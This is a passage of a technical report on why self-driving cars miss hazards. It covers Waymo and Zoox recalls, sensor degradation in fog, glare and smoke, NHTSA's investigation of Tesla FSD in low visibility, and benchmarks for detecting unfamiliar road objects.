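Waymo filed a recall for closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of the month it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo called the circumstances unusual and said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. Eleven entries in 40 days is about one every four days, which is not very unusual for the fleet as a whole, though it could still be rare per mile. According to Wilkins, the filing refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That wording supports the explanation that the cars misread the lanes, but it doesn't rule out bad decisions.

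It is hard to tell how much the June software helped. Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, so its cars may have encountered many more closures in the autumn than in the spring. Waymo has not published the share of closures that its cars handled correctly. The autumn incidents still show that the software had not solved the problem.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car apparently recognised the signal but did not keep following it when the officer was hidden. An instruction to stay stopped still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer, so the software has to retain the instruction as well as recognise the gesture. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

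### Is smoke noise or an obstacle?

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Emergency crews put out cones only afterwards, blocking two of the three through lanes.

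Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 cars in July because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox left the cause field blank, so the record does not show how the software processed the smoke. Designers have good reasons to make driving software ignore smoke, but the software could just as plausibly mistake smoke for something solid.

Smoke particles scatter laser light, so a lidar may receive faint echoes from many points inside a plume. These echoes move from one sweep to the next, much like those from rain, exhaust or steam, and developers filter them out to avoid phantom braking. Suppose the software registers an obstacle only if the same grid cell returns an echo in three consecutive sweeps, and that the sweeps are independent. A cell of thin smoke that returns an echo in 30 per cent of sweeps would register as an obstacle only 2.7 per cent of the time, while a cell of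 thick smoke that returns one in 90 per cent of sweeps would register 73 per cent of the time.

Requiring lidar and radar to agree that something is an obstacle would make the software more likely to ignore smoke. Radar waves are far longer than a smoke particle and pass through smoke almost unaffected, so even thick smoke may not count as an obstacle.

A self-driving car needs a separate category for smoke, with a response such as slowing early and taking another route. Smoke is not solid, so an emergency stop could cause a needless collision from behind. But the car should not ignore heavy smoke across a road, because it is a sign of fire and may hide firefighters, hoses or a stationary fire engine.

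A filter like the one above could explain why the Zoox car first drove into the smoke and then braked hard. The software might have discarded the thin smoke at the edge of the plume, then treated the thicker smoke farther in as a wall. The car could equally have braked because it detected a fire engine or a person at close range.

The record best supports the explanation that the software misread the sensor data. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the regulator's letter to Zoox, says the car failed to detect the smoke, which allowed it to enter an area of low visibility. Zoox released new software on 15 July without changing the sensors, so it presumably found that the existing sensors could supply enough information. It described the update as improving a capability the cars already had. The company found no other event of this kind, but the recalled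 software had been on the road only since 23 April, in a fleet of about a hundred cars that may rarely have encountered heavy smoke.

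## What happens when glare, fog or dust blinds a sensor and the car does not notice?

Glare, fog and dust can hide a stopped vehicle from a car's sensors while the software keeps producing a normal-looking description of the road. If the software does not detect the reduced visibility, the car carries on at the same speed. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may get no warning.

### What each sensor loses

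Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, calculate the brightness of each camera pixel as

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here *J* is the object's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance and *β* is the density of the fog. As *t* falls towards zero, a lorry, a wall and an empty road all take on the brightness of the fog. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo shrinks by a factor of exp(−2*βd*). The table applies both formulas at 49 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 40 mph. Visibility means the distance at which an object keeps 5 per cent of its contrast.

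| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 49 m | Lidar echo left at 49 m |
|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 23% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.3% |

A lidar can often work with a small fraction of its normal echo, but with 50 m visibility, the simulated lidar received almost nothing from beyond 36 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 36 m only if it is travelling at less than about 34 mph.

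Fog also produces its own echoes, which can be stronger than those from objects. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, parked vehicles 10 to 20 m from a research lidar and blew artificial fog in between. Typical lidars keep only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. In the thickest fog, where the vehicles' echoes had fallen below 40 per cent of their normal strength, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9 per cent of the pulses aimed at it. A commercial lidar might therefore have discarded most of the evidence of a vehicle less than 20 m away. The research lidar recorded the complete returning signal, which still contains some of the weaker echoes, and better processing could recover part of what typical lidars discard.

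Radar works far better in fog because its 4 mm waves are much longer than fog droplets, which measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Dust affects the three sensors in much the same way as fog, but a passing lorry can raise a cloud of it in a second or two.

Glare mainly affects cameras. Suppose a stopped car has a brightness of 20 in the image and the road behind it has a brightness of 40. If light from a low sun scatters in the lens and adds 200 to both, they become 220 and 240, and the car is only 8 per cent darker than the road instead of 50 per cent. With a little more sun, both reach the camera's maximum value and the difference disappears. Sunlight also adds background noise to lidar, but does not affect radar.

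Dirt stays on the sensor and hides the same part of the scene in every frame. It can block a camera's lens or a lidar's window, and a thick layer of wet mud or ice can also weaken a radar's signal.

### Why can a washed-out image look like an empty road?

An object detector returns an empty list both when the road is empty and when it is full of vehicles the detector cannot detect.

Panwar and colleagues trained a camera detector on clear images and then tested it in fog with 50 m visibility. In clear weather it found 62 of every 100 vehicles and raised about 15 false alarms. In the fog it found 25 and raised about 11. Most of its detections in fog were still correct and it raised fewer false alarms, so its output would look normal even though it was missing three-quarters of the vehicles.

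Some of those vehicles were practically invisible, because the test counted vehicles up to 100 m away. But a detector trained on foggy images found 59 of every 100, so most of the failure came from the first detector not using information that was in the images. Software that removed the fog from the images before detection helped less, finding 44 of every 100 at best.

Poor images can also make the software report road where there is none. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a simulated night drive in which a camera network labelled gravel and the road's shoulder as drivable, and the car left the carriageway at a bend.

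### How can a car tell that it cannot see?

The simplest check examines the image itself. Fog and glare flatten contrast and blur edges, and a monitor can measure both without knowing what is in the scene. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a network that estimates the type and severity of any degradation from a single image, marks the unreliable regions and gives the camera an overall health score. Its average error was low, at 0.064, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test used twelve artificial kinds of damage applied to ordinary driving photographs. Real glare on a dirty windscreen could look different, and a plain grey road under a grey sky has little contrast even without fog.

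A car can use mapped landmarks to tell an empty road from one its camera can't see clearly. Suppose the stored map lists 20 signs and poles between 50 and 100 m ahead, and the camera normally finds 18 of them. If it finds only six, visibility has probably dropped, even if the road looks empty. The car can't run this check on a road with few landmarks, and a lorry in front can hide them all. A car without a detailed map could instead measure how far ahead it can follow the lane markings.

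A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare them. If radar detects a vehicle at 60 m and the camera shows clear road, at least one of them is wrong. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* turns these conflicts into a degradation score, which rose reliably in simulation as sensors went out of alignment. Setting a threshold for the score is difficult because one scene scored about 0.07 with every sensor working as intended, close to the 0.09 scored by an example from the alignment tests.

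In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded radar, lidar and camera data from a car in controlled rain and fog, by day and night, instead of using simulations. They used the recordings to develop a method that finds which part of the data has degraded and how badly. This is more useful than a single alarm for the whole car, because low sun may ruin only the part of the image that contains the lane ahead.

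Once the software has an estimate of each sensor's reliability, it can give the worse one less weight. The night-driving paper tests such a method and reports that a colour shift in the image may barely change the reliability estimate, and that the estimate stops being informative when a sensor's data is completely corrupted. The paper suggests adding an external signal of sensor health or a fallback policy for those cases.

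### How early must the warning come?

A supervising driver who gets a warning has to look up, understand the scene and brake. Road designers assume that stopping from 65 mph takes 196 m, including the distance covered during a 2.5-second reaction time. If glare hides a stopped vehicle from the camera but not from the driver, the warning therefore has to come nearly 7 seconds before the car would reach it. With only one second's warning, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver started to brake.

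Fog is harder because it blinds the driver too. With 50 m visibility, the same driver can stop in time only at about 26 mph or slower. Slowing from 65 to 26 mph takes about 7.6 seconds and 177 m, including reaction time, so the warning has to come well before the car enters the fog.

*Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) simulated lidars in two densities of fog. In the thicker fog, they detected a vehicle approaching from the side only 3.5 to 4.5 seconds before it arrived. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would have one to two seconds left to brake. Extending the lidar's range added about a second of warning. Increasing its resolution added none, presumably because extra beams don't help if none of their echoes get through the fog.

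### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has been investigating this failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The agency opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. That crash happened in November 2023, when a 2021 Model Y hit a parked Toyota SUV, InsideEVs reports. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

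On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another with an injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA paper that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

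Tesla had introduced software to detect degraded vision when it began moving to cameras alone in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. By Tesla's account, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

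NHTSA's paper opening the engineering analysis (2026) raises concerns about both the original and the updated software. It gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754 and lists six more incidents for review. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is not a crash rate, because not all of those cars use FSD regularly and only the miles driven in poor visibility matter here. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

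In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks for the numbers needed to judge whether a warning comes in time: how long FSD takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before it disengages. If the software takes 3 seconds to recognise glare and another second to alert the driver, the glare has to come into view nearly 11 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle at 65 mph.

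NHTSA also asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased missed detections. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alert that sounded too often, and NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

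In April 2025 Tesla said that a camera technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The technique could plausibly help if the camera's usual image processing was discarding detail in very bright areas, but it can't restore light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The investigation still seemed to be open in early December 2026, with no public sign of a recall or closure. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed it as an engineering analysis in October, and *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article of 5 December from the Chinese car account 试驾备忘录 (2026), also treated it as ongoing.

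### Are cameras enough?

Tesla removed radar from its new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. According to InsideEVs, it also stopped using the radar in older cars, so those cars no longer benefit from having the hardware.

The argument for using only cameras starts from the fact that people drive by sight. Cameras are cheap, and a company that uses one kind of sensor can put all its training data and computing into interpreting it, without having to choose between conflicting readings from different sensors. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". This is a reasonable complaint about older car radars, which gave false alarms for overhead signs.

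Some of the controlled tests support this side. Training alone restored nearly all the performance that Panwar and colleagues' detector had lost in fog. When the researchers added radar to a system with cameras and lidar, its detection score in the thickest fog rose only from 0.655 to 0.663, out of 1. But the radar covered an area containing just 43 per cent of the vehicles, and the simulation left out the strength of the radar's echoes, which such systems rely on heavily. The test also provides little evidence about adding radar to cameras alone.

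Extra sensors do not guarantee a backup. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested two models that build road maps from cameras and lidar. When the camera data was missing, their accuracy fell by 40.0 and 68.9 per cent, even though the lidar data was intact. The models had evidently learned to depend on the cameras, so lidar alone could not replace them.

The argument for using different types of sensor is that they measure different physical quantities. A camera-only system infers distance from the image, so when fog washes out the image, the system cannot detect the object or estimate its distance. Radar measures distance and speed directly through the fog. On this view, a conflict between sensors is useful information, and the car can respond by slowing down while it checks which one is right.

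In the same messages, Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now common. The argument that lidar costs too much has also weakened. According to the December article, car lidars in China now cost on the order of 1,000 yuan (about $140), and cars priced around 100,000 yuan have begun to include them.

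NHTSA also asked Tesla for all the supporting material for an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss, but the title is thin evidence for that. NHTSA, which has the document, describes it more cautiously as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

Radar also might not have prevented the fatal crash. The Model Y hit a parked vehicle, which conventional radar software might have discarded because it was stationary. Radar would have been more likely to help in crashes where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead.

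In poor visibility, the case for multiple sensors is stronger than the case for cameras alone, especially for a car with no human to take over, though this evidence doesn't show which design has fewer crashes overall. A camera-only car could still be safe if it reliably measured how far it could see and slowed down to match. The crashes NHTSA reviewed suggest that Tesla's cars did not do this reliably.

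### Why two sensors can fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a stopped vehicle on 1 per cent of approaches. If their misses were independent, both would miss it on 0.01 × 0.01 of approaches, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of approaches are in thick fog, where each sensor misses the vehicle 40 per cent of the time. Fog then accounts for 0.8 percentage points of each sensor's 1 per cent, and each misses only about 0.2 per cent of the vehicles in clear air. Both sensors miss the vehicle on

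0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

of approaches, or about one in 310. Each sensor is exactly as reliable as before, but the pair is 32 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests, and nearly all of the joint misses happen in fog.

The next table adds a third sensor that also misses 1 per cent of vehicles overall.

| Sensors | If all misses were independent | With shared fog |
|---|---|---|
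| Camera and lidar | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 310 |
| Camera, lidar and a second lidar | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |
| Camera, lidar and a radar unaffected by fog | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

The radar reduces joint misses about 40 times as much as the second lidar does, although both have the same average reliability. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the sensors' misses were independent within the fog. A dense patch of fog in front of a dark vehicle may cause the camera and both lidars to miss it at once.

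Detecting the fog also helps. If the original pair of sensors had a monitor that detected 95 per cent of thick fog and kept the car from driving into it, joint misses would fall to about one in 6,100 approaches. But comparing the camera with the lidar would be a poor way to detect fog, because both show a clear road when fog hides the vehicle from them.

Low sun can also make it harder to monitor the driver, who is the backup when the cameras fail. Tesla uses a cabin camera for this, but Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, the monitoring does not work when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers wear sunglasses in bright sun, when glare is most likely to blind the forward cameras. Checking for hands on the wheel can partly compensate, but it doesn't show whether the driver is looking at the road.

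## Can a system recognise an object or scene it was never trained on?

Even in good light and with clean sensors, a self-driving car can meet something that never appeared in its training data, such as a mattress or a horse-drawn carriage. Researchers call sensor data unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. Current software can often pick out unfamiliar objects in photographs, but it does much worse with lidar data. The software may not react to a flooded lane at all, because the picture may contain nothing unfamiliar.

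### How can a network be 97 per cent sure that debris is road?

A network that labels images has a fixed list of classes. For each pixel it calculates a score *z* for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Take a network with only four classes, and a pixel that shows a piece of dark debris.

| Class | Score *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
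|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 148.4 | 96.9% |
| Vehicle | 1 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| Pavement | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1% |
| Person | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

The four probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, and there is no row for "none of these". The 97 per cent only means that "road" fits the debris much better than the other three labels, though it could still fit badly. A pixel of clean asphalt that scores 12, 8, 7.5 and 6 also gets a 97 per cent probability of being "road", because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

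Every training example belongs to one of a fixed list of classes, so the network learns to separate those classes but isn't trained to handle an object that fits none of them. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) shows a lidar network that labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty.

### Scores that measure strangeness

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest probability, which gives the debris 0.03. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses a score of this kind to mark suspicious parts of an image, but the debris would fall below its threshold of 0.1.

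Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the information softmax throws away. In its basic form, the energy of an input is

*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The debris has an energy of −5.0 and the clean asphalt −12.0, so a threshold of −8 separates them even though their probabilities are identical. In a real example from the paper, a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles was 99 per cent confident about a photograph of a house number and almost 100 per cent confident about a familiar picture, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images also accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar ones when it was based on softmax confidence, and 33 per cent when it was based on energy.

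That advantage has not carried over to lidar. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) applied both scores to five networks on real roads. They measured how often a random point on a strange object gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary point. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Energy did worse than the highest probability with four of the five networks, and with three it fell below 50 per cent. Energy only works if the network's output scores are lower for strange objects, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

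### Training on pasted-in objects

Developers can also paste objects from other photographs into street scenes and train the network to be unsure about them. In the four-class example, the target would be 25 per cent for each class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this method, called outlier exposure, with training that directly pushes the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. In Liu and colleagues' image tests, outlier exposure accepted 8.5 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar, and energy training accepted 3.3 per cent. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) found that training for uncertain answers on unknown objects beat other recent methods.

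The weakness of training on pasted objects is that the network may learn to detect the pasting. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a pasted object often has the wrong lighting or sits at an unnatural angle, clues that real debris doesn't provide. Mu and colleagues add that such training teaches the network to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone or a bin has a familiar texture, so the network may ignore it even in the middle of a lane.

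To fix this, they cut ordinary objects out of street photographs and moved them onto the road, producing more than 6,000 training images. Adding these raised the detector's average precision on one set of real anomalies from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent. The gain was modest, though scores on this test were already high, and the detector still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

### Reconstruction and occupancy

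Reconstruction methods estimate what the road would look like if it were empty. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) erases one patch of road at a time, fills the gap from its surroundings and compares the result with the original picture. An object disappears in the reconstruction, so it stands out in the comparison. The method needs no list of known objects, but shadows and road repairs can disappear too. It is also likely to miss a flood that covers the lane from kerb to kerb, because the surroundings of each patch are also water and the software will fill the gap with more of it.

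Occupancy prediction extends the occupancy grid to three dimensions. A neural network predicts which small cells of the space around the car are full, including some that the sensors can't see directly. A planner can then avoid a full cell without knowing what is in it.

Cell size limits what this method can detect. If the cells are 40 cm tall and the lowest layer contains the road surface, a strip of tyre 15 cm high lies entirely within cells already marked as occupied. Floodwater and pits can still be mistaken for clear road, as they are in an ordinary grid, although software could detect a pit by checking for something solid under the lane.

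The network also has to learn what occupied space looks like, and it learns from familiar scenes. *OccProphet* (2025), which forecasts occupancy from cameras, reports worse predictions on a dataset it was not trained on. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, added a score for unknown objects to an occupancy network. The score ranked a strange cell above an ordinary one 65.5 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. A car could still avoid an object that the score fails to flag if the network marks its cells as occupied, even with the wrong label.

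### What do the benchmarks measure?

*Lost and Found* (2016) was the first dataset devoted to small road hazards, with more than 2,000 labelled frames from stereo cameras. Its team placed 42 types of object on roads around Stuttgart, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) reused some of those frames and added street photographs with pasted-in objects.

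*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 varied photographs, in which any previously unseen object counts as an anomaly. The obstacle track has 412 images of mostly small objects on the road, 85 of them taken at night or in bad weather, according to *RbA* (2022).

Most of these tests use two measures. One is average precision, which ranks all the pixels from most to least suspicious. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a strange object, and the measure averages it over each point where lowering the threshold finds another strange pixel. If the ranking begins strange, ordinary, strange, and there are only two strange pixels, precision is 1/1 at the first strange pixel and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 83 per cent.

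The other measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection. Researchers lower the threshold until the software flags 95 per cent of the strange pixels, then calculate the share of ordinary pixels it also flags.

Both measures favour large objects. If an image contains a 10,000-pixel sofa and a distant 144-pixel strip of tyre, software that finds the sofa but misses the tyre still detects 98.6 per cent of the strange pixels. *OoDIS* (2024) therefore relabelled images from the older benchmarks so that researchers can score whole objects.

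### The best results so far

The next table gives scores from SegmentMeIfYouCan. PEBAL and UNO are earlier methods that Mu and colleagues list for comparison. The SAFe method, from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), estimates how common each combination of image features is in normal street scenes.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
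|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Pixel scores have improved greatly since 2022 and have little room left to rise. Detecting whole objects is harder. On the same obstacle images, SAFe's average precision falls from 95.5 per cent for pixels to 41.7 per cent for objects. Part of the drop comes from requiring accurate outlines, but even when an outline has to overlap the real object by only half, the score is 66.7 per cent.

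The two 2026 methods also differ in speed. LARAD takes 0.073 seconds per image, during which a car at 40 mph travels 1.3 m. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds, during which the same car travels about 138 m, nearly three times the distance it needs to stop. SAFe is therefore far too slow to trigger braking, but it could help engineers search recorded drives for strange objects.

High scores can also depend on where the training images came from. Delić and colleagues report results from ISSU, a newer benchmark with its own training images. On still images of road obstacles, UNO had a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent when trained on ISSU's images and 90.8 per cent when trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of city photographs. SAFe's rate rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, so some methods carry over to new places, at least for obstacles on the road. But for unusual objects anywhere in the scene, SAFe's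 average precision on still images fell from 58.8 to 32.1 per cent.

### Why lidar results are so much lower

Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on roads and recorded them with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. The best of their five baseline methods trained three networks separately and treated disagreement between them as a sign of something unfamiliar. Its average precision was about 5 per cent. Training a network with an extra class for miscellaneous objects gave 3.9 per cent.

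*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduced a better method, LIDO, which learns how the lidar features of each known class are distributed. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) then added camera images to LIDO. This raised average precision on the validation recordings from 27.5 to 35.7 per cent and cut the false-alarm rate from 34.9 to 10.6 per cent. The combined method runs at 21.8 frames per second, which is fast enough for a moving car.

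A false-alarm rate of 10.6 per cent is still very high. The recordings average about 99,000 points per scan, and only 45 of those belong to strange objects. To find 42 of the 45, ReinSeg also flags about 10,500 ordinary points. Software can discard many of these by grouping points and tracking them over time, so they don't amount to thousands of phantom objects, but it has to do this filtering before the car can brake.

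Adding cameras doesn't always help. ReinSeg lets the images change each lidar feature by at most 10 per cent of its size, and without that limit much of the benefit disappears. When Yan and colleagues combined cameras and lidar in another network without such a limit, it became worse at ranking strange points above ordinary ones with all five scores they tried.

Their dataset is also a harder test, with 12,661 frames, including some at night and in rain and snow. LIDO had the lowest false-alarm rate on it, 32.7 per cent, and its average precision was 4.4 per cent. When the researchers fixed a threshold in advance, as a car would have to, the region LIDO flagged overlapped the real strange objects by only 1.07 per cent.

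### Can vision-language models do better?

A vision-language model is trained on a huge number of pictures and their descriptions, which probably include mattresses, deer and floods even if the driving data contain none. The method that takes the least computation is to measure how well a camera frame matches a phrase. *Vision and Language* (2026) does this with phrases such as "hazard on the road", which need no list of objects. Its test set has about 34,000 frames with hazards and 34,000 without. Hazards are far rarer on real roads, so a method that scores well on this balanced set could still raise a great many false alarms in a car.

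*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to warn of accidents and tests it on 2,211 simulated collisions filmed from the roadside, a view it had not trained on. The model gave a warning in 88.9 per cent of them, on average 7.3 seconds before impact. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without special training, rarely gave one. But every clip ended in a collision, so a system that warned constantly would have scored 100 per cent.

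Even when a system correctly flags something as unknown, the planner may not have enough information to choose a response. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VOLA* that a deer and a mattress may both be "unknown" but call for different responses. Their model rates each pixel for how drivable that spot is and how serious a collision there would be. The collision rating is much like the damage score in Waymo's 2024 recall over utility poles. The model uses a vision-language model's internal features in a single pass, without generating text, which should save time.

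The model was trained on 3,752 simulated frames and then tested on photographs of real anomalies. It gave the correct severity for 69.4 per cent of the pixels, averaged over the severity levels, compared with 57.1 per cent for the best model without language training and 53.9 per cent for the best model that relied on prompts. General knowledge evidently helps, although nearly a third of the ratings were still wrong.

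This may not help with water because of how VOLA's training labels are set. The simulator's map determines which lane is suitable to drive on, and red lights and objects can lower the lane's rating. A flooded lane keeps the highest rating unless someone labels the water as an object.

Developers can ask a vision-language model directly whether a scene shows a flood. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives such models a list of 232 concepts to recognise without special training, including 12 weather conditions and 42 conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. This approach works only for hazards that someone has thought to list.

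### Waymo's collection of rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's test of how end-to-end driving models handle unusual scenes, which uses 4,021 recorded clips with views from eight cameras. In a trial of the selection method, automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles from 6.39 million miles of driving, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of what they checked. The kinds of situation they kept make up roughly 0.03 per cent of driving. The debris category includes flooded roads and roadside fires as well as loose objects.

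The selection rules depend heavily on labels that Waymo's software generated. A hazard that the software did not recognise is less likely to be in the dataset, so the clips may under-represent the misses that matter most here. Searches with Gemini and manual selection probably add some of the hazards that the labels missed.

Human experts rate three possible paths in each clip from 0 to 10. A model that stays close to one of these paths gets that path's rating, and its score falls as it moves away, but never below 4. The best entry that Xu and colleagues describe, a language-model planner called Poutine, scored 7.99. Two other language-model planners scored 7.74 and 7.56, while a planner without a language model scored 7.78. Fine-tuning a simple Gemini-based planner on the rare clips raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22 in an internal test.

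These averages are weak evidence of how well a model handles floods, because a model that scored 8.2 on 95 per cent of the clips and the minimum of 4 on the rest would also average 7.99. The scoring is also too loose for a hazard with a definite edge. At 40 mph, a model's position after five seconds can be 7.2 m farther along the road than the expert-rated path and still earn full marks. If the rated path stops 5 m before the water, the model's path could end about 2 m into it.

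The three language-model planners also write out their reasoning before they choose a path. At 40 mph, each extra second this takes adds 18 m to the stopping distance, so a car needs a faster system for anything that appears at short range.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

An anomaly detector compares a scene with its training data, which doesn't directly measure danger. A carriage in the next lane or a drawing on the asphalt is unusual but usually harmless. A flooded lane is dangerous but may look like a flat grey surface between two kerbs, much like thousands of wet roads in the training data. In the energy example, if the water scores −11, the threshold of −8 flags the debris but not the flood.

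Most of the benchmarks don't test whether a detector can recognise hazards such as water, a pit or a closed lane. Nekrasov et al. and Yan et al. both define anomalies as physical objects, so a detector could score 100 per cent on their data without having to recognise any of these hazards.

Efforts to reduce false alarms could make floods harder to detect. SAFe uses a separate model to find everything that looks like road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, and sets the anomaly score there to the minimum so that it doesn't flag a drawing on the road. Standing water can look like most of these, so the same step could erase a high anomaly score from the first stage.

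The next table is a judgement based on how the methods work, since no published test compares them on all four hazards.

| Method | Unfamiliar object | Cone or bin in the lane | Open pit | Lane-wide still water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability or energy | Sometimes | Rarely, because it looks familiar | Only if it looks odd | Rarely |
| Training with pasted-in objects | Often | If training included misplaced objects | Unlikely | Unlikely |
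| Reconstruction | Often, if it contrasts with the road | Often | At close range | Unlikely |
| Occupancy prediction | If it is tall enough | Yes, but not what the cone means | If the software checks for missing ground | Unlikely |
| Vision-language model | Often | Often, and perhaps what it means | If the opening is visible | If trained or asked about floods, and the water is visible |

Training a detector specifically for water is more promising than treating water as an anomaly. Developers already know that roads flood, so they can collect examples to train it on. The detector may work poorly at a new site, as the Brisbane flood tests showed, but engineers can at least measure how often it misses water, which they can't learn from a high score on a benchmark of chairs and mattresses.

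## How far does restricting where and when the car drives remove the danger?

An operator whose cars can't reliably recognise a hazard can try to keep them away from it. Limits on speed, road type and area work fairly well because a car can easily check them. A ban on flooded roads is much harder to enforce, because the car has to recognise a flood in order to obey the ban.

### How is an ODD written down?

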